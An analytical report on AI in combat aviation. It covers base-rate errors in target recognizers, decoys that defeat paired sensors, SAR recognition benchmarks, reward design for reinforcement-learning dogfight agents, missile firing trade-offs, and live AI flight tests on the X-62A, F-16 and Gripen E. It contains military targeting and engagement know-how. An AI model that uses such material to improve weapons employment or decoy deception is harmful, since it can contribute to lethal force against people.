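Even a recogniser with low error rates can be wrong most of the time when it reports a target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recogniser examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It reports 95 per cent of the real targets, but also wrongly reports 2 per cent of the other 9,900 objects as targets. That makes 95 correct reports and 198 false ones, so only about 32 per cent of its reports are correct.

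This recogniser classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 98 per cent accurate. Yet most of its alarms are false, because harmless objects far outnumber targets. About 84 per cent of the alarms would be correct if 1,000 of the objects were targets, but fewer than 5 per cent would be if only 10 were. An accuracy figure from a test range full of targets is therefore a poor guide to what share of alarms will be correct over a stretch of sea with few targets.

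A second sensor of a different kind, with the same error rates, can remove most of the false alarms if an object counts as a target only when both sensors mark it. If their errors are independent, the second sensor confirms about 90 of the 95 real targets and only 4 of the 198 false alarms, so about 96 per cent of the remaining alarms are real targets.

The calculation is shorter with odds. Before any alarm, the odds that an object is a target are 1 to 99. An alarm is 47.5 times (95 divided by 2) as likely for a real target as for anything else, so it multiplies the odds by 47.5, giving about 0.48 to 1. A second independent alarm multiplies them by 47.5 again, giving about 23 to 1.

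However, the pair misses about 10 real targets, compared with 5 for one sensor. Accepting an alarm from either sensor would catch almost every target but produce about 392 false alarms, and only one alarm in five would indicate a real target.

### When sensors make the same mistake

Two sensors have independent errors if a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. In war, sensor errors are often not independent, sometimes because the enemy has tried to fool both sensors at once. For example, a good decoy missile launcher might have a heater inside and metal reflectors outside, so that it resembles the real launcher in both infrared and radar.

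If 50 of the 198 false alarms in the example came from decoys like this, and the second sensor was as likely to mark a decoy as a real target, it would confirm about 48 of the decoys and 3 of the other false alarms.

| Rule for counting an object as a target | Real targets | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor marks it | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Both sensors mark it, independent errors | 90 | 4 | 96% |
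| Both sensors mark it, 50 good decoys | 90 | 51 | 64% |

Weather can also affect both sensors at once. Heavy rain weakens an infrared picture and adds clutter to some radar pictures. Unfamiliar equipment causes shared mistakes too. In the SA-20 case, every F-35 with the same library would have had the same gap, so checking with a second F-35 would not have helped. Two models can also share a weakness if engineers trained them on the same pictures. If every training picture shows a launcher on open ground, both may fail when the launcher is under trees.

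Project Overwatch raises a similar problem. Lockheed Martin calls the model's identification "independent", apparently because the model produced it separately from the existing system. If both used the same antennas, a misleading signal could have led both to the same wrong answer, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than a match between radar and infrared. The company hasn't published how often the two disagreed or which was right when they did.

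### Tests under changed conditions

The best public evidence on these failures comes from synthetic-aperture radar. This radar combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image, and it works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, divides recognition into detection, which locates possible targets in a large image, and classification, which determines what each one is. A useful system has to cope with new types of target, partly hidden objects and jamming.

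For 30 years researchers have mostly tested classification on MSTAR, a set of American radar images of ten military vehicles. Current models score almost 99 per cent on it, but the standard test is easy because the training and test images are taken from similar angles. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) explains that the radar looks down at 17 degrees in the training images and at 15 degrees in the test images. Most of the public images also come from a single grassy site, so a model can learn to associate a vehicle with the ground around it.

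In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a harder test at China's National University of Defense Technology. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings, including a city, a factory and woodland, and collected more than 190,000 images. They trained ten classification models on images from some conditions and tested them on images from others. SARATR-X, which the team had developed earlier, performed best in familiar conditions.

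| What changed between training and test | SARATR-X | Best of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (similar conditions) | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation, the orientation of the radio waves | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Steepness of the view (trained at 15°, tested at 30° to 60°) | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Surroundings (trained on open ground, tested among buildings and trees) | 19.5% | 33.6% |

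The models were still fairly accurate when the radar settings changed, but did badly when the viewpoint or background changed. In woodland, SARATR-X was right 2.7 per cent of the time, close to the 2.5 per cent expected from guessing at random among 40 types. Trees and buildings hide parts of a vehicle and add radar echoes of their own. HDANet, which was also trained to separate the vehicle from its background, did best in new surroundings but was still wrong about two times in three.

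These results probably overstate the problem for a military system. Telling 40 civilian vehicles apart, some of them similar cars, is harder than telling a missile launcher from a lorry. Liu and colleagues also withheld whole categories of training image, and the same models did well when the training covered every condition. Varied training data would therefore solve much of the problem, but air forces lack it for enemy equipment. Governments hide their newest weapons, and according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, pedestrians are easier to photograph from every angle than Russian or Chinese missiles. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images based on real ones.

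That article, which Defense One published in December 2021, also describes a test of an experimental US Air Force recogniser. The Air Force first gave the program data from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then data from a different sensor looking at several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said that the program was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test doesn't show which change caused the errors. Simpson gave no sample size. Air Force Times has since described the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One described a test with substituted data.

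Simpson was more worried about the program's confidence, which stayed at about 90 per cent. He blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy matters in a cockpit because the confidence score normally determines whether the pilot sees a label or "unknown". If the score stays this high when the program is wrong, most of its mistakes would probably appear as firm identifications. Pilots are also less likely to question them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

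## How is an AI taught to fight another aircraft?

Developers teach an AI agent to dogfight through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The agent fights tens of thousands of simulated battles, and developers score the results. People can't label a dogfight the way they label pictures to train a target recogniser, because a pilot adjusts the controls many times a second and the best move depends on what the opponent does next.

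DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI agents, in 2019 and 2020. Lockheed Martin's team came second, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail how the team built and trained its agent.

### The learning loop

At each step of a simulated fight, the agent receives the state, a list of numbers that describes the situation. In the trials, this included the position, speed and attitude (which way an aircraft points and banks) of both aircraft, as well as the agent's own fuel and thrust. The agent then chooses an action, which in the trials meant a throttle setting and a position for each of the controls that roll, pitch and yaw the aircraft. JSBSim, an open-source flight physics program, computes how an F-16 would respond. The agent then receives a new state and a reward, which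 can be positive, negative or zero. This loop ran 50 times per simulated second.

A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. In Lockheed's agent, the policy was a neural network, and training adjusted it to make actions that had led to high rewards more likely. Lockheed chose an algorithm that also rewards the agent for varying its actions, because an agent that always repeats its best move so far will never find a better one.

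A good move in a dogfight may earn nothing at first. A pilot might climb and give up a poor shot now to get a better one later. The agent therefore tries to maximise the discounted return, a sum of all future rewards in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ is the reward at the step after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, which Pope and colleagues set to 0.99. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 61 per cent of its value, and one ten seconds away counts for less than 1 per cent. These settings effectively train the policy to maximise reward over only the next few seconds.

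### Scoring a simulated dogfight

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation for the trials. Two F-16s fought for up to 300 seconds, using only guns. An aircraft damaged its opponent, without firing individual bullets, whenever the opponent was inside its gun zone, a cone 2 degrees wide that began 500 feet ahead of its nose and ended at 3,000 feet. Damage per second rose from zero at the far end of the cone to its maximum at the near end. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or flew below 1,000 feet. If both survived the full 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

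The simulation rewarded an agent only for damage. The cone is about 105 feet across at its widest, so an untrained agent would almost never get an opponent into it and would have no rewards to learn from. Lockheed's engineers therefore added rewards for progress towards a shot, a practice called reward shaping. With advice from fighter pilots, they rewarded the agent for pointing its nose at the opponent from behind and for closing in from that position, and penalised it for letting the opponent do the same. They also set a penalty for low flying that rose steeply at around 1,300 feet, so that the agent would learn to pull up before it reached the 1,000-foot limit.

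Small changes to these rewards produced policies that fought very differently. Lockheed trained one policy, called "control zone", to get behind the opponent and stay where the opponent could do little to escape. For two other policies, the engineers replaced the reward for being behind the opponent with one for simply pointing at it. Both learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

Engineers also have to penalise bad flying that the score would otherwise ignore. Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents at Turkish Aerospace to fly loops and rolls. Large changes between consecutive commands made the aircraft oscillate, so the team subtracted points for them.

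### When is a head-on attack worth the risk?

A head-on attack is dangerous because the aircraft approach each other so fast. If each flies at 400 knots, the distance between them shrinks by about 1,350 feet per second. They cross the gun zone in less than two seconds, and if neither turns away, they collide about 0.4 seconds later.

Whether an agent learns to take this risk depends on the rewards. In an invented example, a head-on attack wins 60 per cent of the time, ends in a collision 10 per cent of the time and otherwise ends in a draw. A more cautious attack wins 40 per cent of the time and otherwise draws. A win is worth 100 points, a draw 0 and a collision minus 100. The head-on attack averages 50 points (60 minus 10) and the cautious one averages 40, so the agent learns to attack head-on.

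| Points for a collision | Head-on attack | Cautious attack | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | Attack head-on |
| −100 | 50 | 40 | Attack head-on |
| −300 | 30 | 40 | Attack cautiously |

With these odds, the choice changes when the penalty passes 200 points. Setting the penalty is therefore partly a military judgement about what an aircraft is worth. A commander might accept −100 for a cheap uncrewed jet, which gives losing the jet the same weight as a win, but would want a far larger penalty if the jet could hit a crewed fighter.

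A very large collision penalty can teach the agent not to fight at all. Suppose a collision loses the agent 10,000 points and even the cautious attack carries a 0.5 per cent risk of one. The agent then loses 50 points on average to collisions, more than the 40 it earns from wins, so it scores higher by flying away. The collision odds also come from the simulator, which may be wrong. If head-on attacks caused collisions 30 per cent of the time in reality, they would score only 30 points with the original penalty, but an agent trained on the simulator's 10 per cent would still prefer them. To avoid relying on the reward alone, engineers can add a separate system that overrides the agent when a collision is close.

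Researchers can also discourage head-on attacks by rewarding them less. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) gave their attack policy 10 points for a kill from directly behind but only 1 point for a kill from the front. The policy lost 5 points if its aircraft crashed or was destroyed by the opponent. An agent that always attacked from the front would need more than five kills per loss to finish with a positive score.

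### Choosing opponents

An agent also needs an opponent to practise against. In self-play, it fights copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. But it may learn to beat only its own style of flying and then lose to an opponent that flies in an unfamiliar way.

Lockheed trained its agent through self-play and against a pool of 30 other opponents. The agent first fought simple scripted aircraft. Once it was winning often enough, the engineers added earlier versions of the agent, its individual policies and imitations of the other teams' agents. The training software picked difficult opponents more often, but gave every opponent at least a 0.2 per cent chance of being picked.

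To measure how much a mixed pool of opponents helped, Selmonaj and colleagues trained an attack policy for the F-16 by self-play, then trained it further against opponents that attacked, manoeuvred for position or fled. In one-on-one fights against the earlier version, the later version won 64 per cent of the time and lost 15 per cent. Some of this improvement may have come from the extra training itself.

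### One policy picks the tactic, others fly it

In Lockheed's hierarchical agent, one policy chose ten times a second which of three others would fly the aircraft. The three were a control-zone policy and two shooting policies, one aggressive and one conservative. Training rewarded the aggressive policy more for close shots, which did the most damage but left it open to a counter-attack. The conservative policy was rewarded equally for shots at any distance within gun range, and it tended to hold a safe firing position.

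None of the three policies was best in every situation. The aggressive shooter did better when a fight began with the agent in an attacking position, while the control-zone policy did better from neutral starts. The engineers trained these policies for up to a month, then spent up to a week training the selector without changing them further. The selector won at least as often as the best single policy against every opponent, and considerably more often against many.

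The selector probably also benefited from making fewer decisions. Pope and colleagues gave it the same discount factor, 0.99, as the policies that moved the controls, but it made 10 choices a second rather than their 50. A reward ten seconds away therefore kept about 37 per cent of its value for the selector, compared with less than 1 per cent for the control policies. The selector could learn to give up a small advantage now for a better position later in the fight.

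Selmonaj and colleagues used a similar design for whole teams. For each aircraft, a commander policy chose whether to attack, get behind an enemy or escape. They trained the commanders in three-against-three fights with a mix of F-16s and slower A-4s, then tested them in larger battles. In ten-against-ten fights, the team with commanders won 83 per cent and lost 11 per cent. A team without commanders, in which each aircraft used a single network, won none and lost 94 per cent.

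This difference doesn't show how much the hierarchy contributed, because the single network also lacked the graded training and the mixed pool of opponents. The enemy was also fairly easy to beat, since it chose its tactics at random in fixed proportions. The gun zone was 3.5 kilometres long and 8 degrees wide, nearly four times as long and four times as wide as the one in AlphaDogfight. An aircraft inside it had an 80 per cent chance of being destroyed at each step, and there were 100 steps a second, so precise aiming mattered much less.

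The team has since connected its agents to a military simulator in which people can fly with or against them. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) describes the connection but reports no results against human pilots.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Eight teams took part, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Aurora Flight Sciences and PhysicsAI finished in the top four, ahead of SoarTech, Perspecta Labs, EpiSys Science and the Georgia Tech Research Institute. The teams ranged from large defence contractors to a firm of four people, and had less than a year to build their agents. After trials in October 2019 and January 2020, they met online for the final from 18 to 20 August 2020. According to Host, in *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot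 in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*, the teams first flew against five agents that the Applied Physics Laboratory had written. Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, won.

On the last day, Heron's agent fought an F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", who flew in a virtual-reality simulator. Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that he had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. The agent won all five of their fights, each in a different scenario. In a separate match, Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0.

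DARPA credited Heron's victory to "aggressive and precise maneuvers" that the pilot couldn't match. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) described the agent's earlier fights against other software as three days of "playing chicken", which suggests that head-on gun attacks were common. The rules encouraged these attacks because an agent lost no points for nearly hitting its opponent, and the only safety limit that Pope and colleagues describe was the 1,000-foot floor. This matches the first row of the invented example above, where a collision carries no penalty and the head-on attack wins easily.

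The simulation also gave the agents the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude at every step, without the errors of real sensors. A human pilot has to keep the other aircraft in sight and judge its movements by eye. Aviation Today (2020) reports that Justin Mock, a weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event, called the aiming of Heron's agent "superhuman" but cautioned that the simulation was far from real F-16 combat training. Accurate aiming was especially valuable in these fights because the gun zone was narrow and agents could correct their aim 50 times a second.

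The score is still good evidence that the agent was better than this pilot at this game, because an evenly matched agent would have won all five fights only about 3 per cent of the time. It is weaker evidence of how much better the agent was, since an agent that wins 55 per cent of its fights has a 5 per cent chance of winning five in a row. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme at DARPA, said that the agent had consistently beaten a human "in this limited environment".

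Lockheed's engineers found that running the same network on a different type of graphics processor changed its outputs by about one part in a million. At 50 actions a second, these differences added up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The engineers solved this by cutting the numbers off after a few decimal places. A real F-16 differs from the JSBSim model by much more than a rounding error, so a win in simulation doesn't guarantee that the network will fly a real aircraft well.

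### Fighting beyond visual range

AlphaDogfight had no missiles, and the agents always knew where their opponents were. Beyond visual range, an agent has to rely on radar tracks that can be wrong or disappear, and it has only a few missiles. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents a free simulator for training agents in these conditions. Sun and Tan work at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China's Air Force Engineering University.

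An agent that can't always see its opponent can try to predict where the opponent will go. In *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026), a simulated reconnaissance drone forecast the paths of hostile aircraft from their recent movements and completed 88 per cent of its missions. But the drone was unarmed and flew at a fixed height, so this is only a first step towards handling hidden opponents in a missile fight.

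Missiles also delay the reward. In a test of the BVR Sim missile model, a missile fired from about 16 nautical miles took 28 or 36 seconds to hit, depending on how it was steered. An agent that makes 50 decisions a second would make 1,800 more during a 36-second flight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for the hit, discounted back to the moment of firing, would be less than a ten-millionth of its full value, and the agent would learn almost nothing from it.

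Sun and Tan let the agent decide only every 0.4 seconds, or 90 times in 36 seconds. With the same discount factor, the reward would keep about 40 per cent of its value. At each decision, the agent chooses how much to change heading, altitude and speed, and whether to fire (mission autonomy). A conventional flight controller then works the control surfaces and throttle (flight autonomy). The simulator selects the target and the missile, which makes the agent's task easier.

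This division also makes it possible to move a policy from one aircraft to another. Sun and Tan took a policy trained only on the F-16 and tested it in four other aircraft types, with 960 one-on-one fights per type against a fixed rule-based opponent. The policy won an average of 45.5 per cent of these fights when the controller was adjusted for each aircraft, and 13.2 per cent when every aircraft used the F-16's controller settings.

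| Aircraft flown | F-16 policy, adjusted controller | F-16 policy, F-16 controller settings | Policy trained on all five, adjusted controller | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% | 65.9% | 31.9% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% | 52.9% | 3.8% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% | 33.5% | 11.4% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% | 77.1% | 44.3% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% | 47.1% | 8.8% |
| Average without the F-16 | 45.5% | 13.2% | 52.7% | 17.1% |

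The effect was clearest in the F-22, where the same policy won 80 per cent of its fights with one controller and none with the controller that used F-16 settings. The policy's tactics were therefore sound, but the controller could not carry them out in the F-22 with those settings. Training on all five aircraft types helped even in the F-16, where the win rate rose from about 53 to 66 per cent, possibly because the training covered a wider range of situations.

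The agent won 45.5 per cent of its fights, and some of the others may have been draws. It faced only one opponent, which followed fixed rules, and a policy that beats one set of rules may do badly against others. Sun and Tan could recover only the overall averages from this older experiment, so they can't say how much the results would vary if they trained the policy again. They also warn that their radar and missile models are simplified, and that the simulator lacks weather and complete models of electronic warfare.

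### Deciding when to shoot

A fighter with four missiles can't fire at every opportunity. Waiting usually brings it closer and improves the chance of a hit, but also gives the opponent time to shoot. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an agent has one missile left. It has a 30 per cent chance of a kill if it fires now and a 60 per cent chance if it waits 15 seconds. A kill earns 100 points and being shot down loses 100. Ignoring what happens after the shot, firing now is worth 30 points on average. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the opponent shoots the agent down first, waiting is worth 44 points (90 per cent of 60, minus 10), so the agent should wait. If that chance is 25 per cent, waiting is worth only 20 points, so the agent should fire now. The two choices are equal when the chance of being shot down first is about 19 per cent.

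To make this choice well, a pilot or an agent needs an estimate of the missile's chance of a kill. Cockpit displays traditionally show range limits, such as the missile's maximum range and the distance within which the target will struggle to escape. In *Poker*, Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2025) describe a model they developed in Brazil that gives the chance of a kill as a percentage. They simulated 10 million missile launches over about 40 days, varying the height, speed and direction of both aircraft, the distance between them, and how soon and how sharply the target turned. They removed unrealistic cases, such as a launch from very low altitude at a very high target, and trained a neural network on the remaining results.

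On simulated launches outside its training data, the network's estimates of the chance of a kill differed from the simulator's by 2.3 percentage points on average, compared with 11.5 points for a simpler statistical model. Some of the network's errors must have been much larger, because its root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was 7.2 points.

These figures measure how well the network reproduces the simulator, which may be wrong about real missiles. The largest uncertainty is what the target will do. Dantas and colleagues assumed, on the advice of military experts, that the target would turn away from the shooter after 15 to 30 seconds. An opponent who turned sooner might have a better chance of escaping than the display suggested. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs further testing to show its practical benefits.

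An agent can also learn when to use its weapons without a separate estimate. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (Jung, Son and colleagues, 2026), an agent flew a simulated F-16 with a gun, five short-range missiles and five countermeasures against incoming missiles. It lost points for each missile or countermeasure it used. The agent first decided whether to use one, then chose a manoeuvre to suit that decision, such as keeping its nose towards the target after a launch to hold the lock. In the hardest test, against an armed opponent that had also learned to fight, it won 76.8 per cent of the time, compared with 65.4 per cent for the best of the four existing methods tested.

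Jung and colleagues studied closer fights than Sun and Tan did, but both teams faced a similar problem of limited weapons. Jung's team, Sun and Tan, Lockheed, and Selmonaj and colleagues all used JSBSim, so a flaw in its F-16 model could affect all four sets of results. Jung and colleagues tested their agent against the same opponents it had trained against. It may have learned those opponents' habits, and its win rate could fall against an enemy that fights differently.

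## What has AI done in real fighter aircraft?

Since December 2022, AI agents have flown American F-16s and the Swedish Gripen E. They have fought mock battles with crewed fighters, evaded simulated missiles and intercepted a training jet. Every opponent was friendly or simulated, and no live missile appears in the published accounts of these tests.

| When | Aircraft | Task | Flights | Opponent or threat | How the agent located it |
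|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | X-62A | Dogfights and beyond-visual-range fights | 12 | Simulated aircraft | From the simulation |
| From September 2023 | X-62A | Dogfights | Number of dogfights not published | Crewed F-16 | The F-16 supplied its own data |
| May–June 2025 | Gripen E, Centaur agent | Beyond-visual-range fights | 3 | Crewed Gripen D on the third flight | The Gripen E's sensors (third flight) |
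| Late 2025 | X-62A | Missile evasion | Not published; over 100 trials | Simulated missile | From a simulated warning |
| April 2026 | X-62A | Intercepts | 8 | Crewed T-38 | Infrared sensor |
| Mid-2026 | Standard F-16 (VENOM) | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Announced November 2026 | Gripen E, Saab's agent | Beyond-visual-range fights | Not published | Not published | Not published |

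### The first flights

The US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base, California, operates the only X-62A, the modified two-seat F-16 that Kendall rode in. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes Lockheed Martin engineer Que Harris as saying that agents send the jet commands "as if they were sending commands into the simulated model". An agent can therefore move from the simulator to the jet without learning new controls.

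The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights with AI agents between 1 and 16 December 2022. The laboratory's own agents flew a real jet against a simulated aircraft beyond visual range. Agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which had also run AlphaDogfight, flew the jet in dogfights against simulated opponents controlled by other AI agents.

EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the dogfighting agents, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, the winner of AlphaDogfight, in 2021. The weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was aboard to take over if anything went wrong. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports that AI flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours,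 or about 85 minutes per flight if that total covers all 12 flights.

DARPA had planned to try the agents in smaller aircraft first, but it skipped that stage and estimates that doing so saved a year or more. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the team had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA didn't describe the differences or report how the agents performed in their fights.

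### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot, which the Air Force announced the following April. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The War Zone places these flights in three test periods between December 2022 and September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that all 21 came before the dogfighting began. By either account, 21 is not the number of dogfights, and none of these sources gives that number.

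The agents started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Kohler writes that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. He doesn't specify whether this was the speed of one jet or their closing speed. Closing speed is more likely, because it would mean each jet was flying at about 600 miles per hour. At that closing speed, the jets would cover the 2,000 feet between them in about 1.1 seconds. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the speed as Mach 2, which is faster than the official figure.

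Agents that stayed at least 2,000 feet away could not have used the point-blank gun attacks that worked in AlphaDogfight, so the live dogfights were a different contest from the one Heron's agent had won.

Safety pilots in the X-62A could disconnect the AI, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. According to The War Zone, the agents also broke none of the training rules that pilots follow in mock combat. These results support the Air Force's claim that a learned agent can fly safely near a crewed jet under test conditions, but they don't show that it fights well.

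The Air Force has not said who won. Hefron told reporters that the outcome was classified, and Niles's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* and The Washington Times (2024) also reported that officials named no winner. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9 per cent of its engagements. In the published remarks, he didn't specify the opponents or whether the fights were simulated, so his figure doesn't show who won the live dogfights.

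Even a published score would be hard to interpret, because the agent had information that an enemy would never provide. According to Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot, the agent in ACE received everything it needed to know about the other aircraft from that aircraft, not from sensors. The agent never had to find the F-16 against the ground or guess which way it was turning. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, Search (2025) estimates that data shared this way may amount to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits every second.

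DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) reports that the tests continued into 2024. Kendall's flight was on 2 May, after a series of trials that Johns Hopkins APL dates from April. According to Air Force News Service's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*, neither he nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls while the agents responded to "a simulated threat". Defense One has since described the opponent as a crewed F-16. Both descriptions may be right if the F-16 was acting as the simulated threat.

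Some X-62A flights have tested software without an AI pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes September 2024 tests in which a human flew the jet while a program kept it within safety limits.

### Evading a missile that wasn't there

In June 2024, Lockheed Martin, which was not among the four developers in the first ACE flights, announced flights in which an AI agent set the heading, speed and altitude of an L-29, a jet trainer belonging to a University of Iowa laboratory. Lockheed Martin (2024) describes eight test cases per flight against a virtual adversary, including head-to-head fights and missile evasion.

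A Lockheed AI agent first controlled the X-62A in late 2025, in a project called Have Remy. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that the jet received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile and took evasive action while the pilot aboard did nothing. The article says the AI detected the missile, but the warning was simulated, so the test covered only the AI's response to it.

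Students at the Test Pilot School chose the scenario and helped shape the training. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports billions of simulated missions and more than 100 test points, which are planned trials within a flight. The company claims the skill carried over well from simulation. It doesn't say how many flights there were, how many of the simulated missiles would have missed, or how a human pilot did with the same warnings.

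The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) lists flares, chaff (strips that reflect radar) and jamming alongside hard turns as defences for pilots under attack. Lockheed describes only the manoeuvring, so it is unclear whether the agent could use the other defences, even in simulation.

### Intercepting a live T-38

The HAVE HEAT tests in April 2026 dealt with part of the problem that Search had described. An agent in the X-62A steered towards a real aircraft using data from the jet's own sensor. The target was a T-38 supersonic trainer with a pilot aboard, according to *USAF Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (Bailey, 2026). The X-62A carried Lockheed's Legion Pod, whose infrared sensor searches for other aircraft and tracks their heat. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) notes that earlier autonomy tests had relied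 more on simulated target data.

Lockheed Martin, which made both the pod and the agent, reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The Air Force's account of the same test, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives neither number. Lockheed defines success only as reaching "a tactical intercept position". It doesn't say how close or at what angle that was, how freely the T-38 could manoeuvre, or how many attempts failed.

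If the agent made only 27 attempts, it succeeded every time. That would be encouraging, but an agent that fails one attempt in ten would still have about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding 27 times in a row.

Lockheed also doesn't explain how the agent got its distance to the T-38, which an infrared sensor usually can't measure. A fighter can estimate the distance by flying across the line of sight and measuring how much the direction to the target changes. If the direction shifts by 3 degrees after 1 nautical mile, a stationary target is about 19 nautical miles away. Mismeasuring the shift as 2.5 degrees would put the target at 23 nautical miles. A moving target makes the calculation harder, and an unexpected turn can make the result badly wrong. The T-38 may have flown predictably, or the agent may have had the distance from another source.

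The published accounts don't specify who sat in the X-62A. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) includes a photograph of an Air Force squadron commander and the school's director of research leaving for a HAVE HEAT mission. Both the X-62A and the T-38 have two seats, so the caption doesn't establish whether they flew in the X-62A.

The X-62A is a one-off test jet carrying an operational infrared pod, although Ron Fehlen, who runs Lockheed's Skunk Works division, said that the test took place "aboard an operational combat aircraft".

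Engineers will next fit the X-62A with a PhantomStrike radar, which should let agents measure distance directly. When the Air Force asked industry about a radar for the jet in 2024, it wanted agents to be able to process the raw data and control the radar themselves, in ways no human operator could. This would be harder than HAVE HEAT, where the pod tracked the T-38 and fed the data to the agent.

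### From one test jet to standard F-16s

The X-62A is an unusually easy aircraft for an agent to fly. Its computers can change how it handles, which an ordinary fighter's can't, so engineers can probably make it fly more like the model the agent trained on.

A programme called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) puts AI agents into standard F-16s instead. The War Zone reported in 2024 that the Air Force was converting six of them. On 16 July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that one was flying from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida under the control of an AI agent. Engineers had added a kit that connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the F-16's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can hand over or take back control with a switch.

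DARPA doesn't name the agent or say how many flights there were or what the jet did. Its announcement is good evidence that the kit works in a standard F-16, but it contains nothing about how well the agent flies or fights.

The converted F-16s are for DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR), the successor to ACE. AIR covers combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft, in which AI agents have incomplete and uncertain information. It should also help make it possible for pilots to direct teams of uncrewed jets. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who then ran AIR, said "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in combat. As with the X-62A, outsiders will be able to judge the answers only if DARPA publishes more than flight announcements.

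### The Gripen E

Sweden tested an agent in a Gripen E fighter against a live aircraft, with real sensor data, almost a year before HAVE HEAT. Saab builds the Gripen E, which was already in series production, and the German defence company Helsing supplied the agent, Centaur. Saab (2025) reports three flights, the first on 28 May 2025, in which the pilot handed control to Centaur for fights beyond visual range. Sweden's defence procurement agency paid for the tests.

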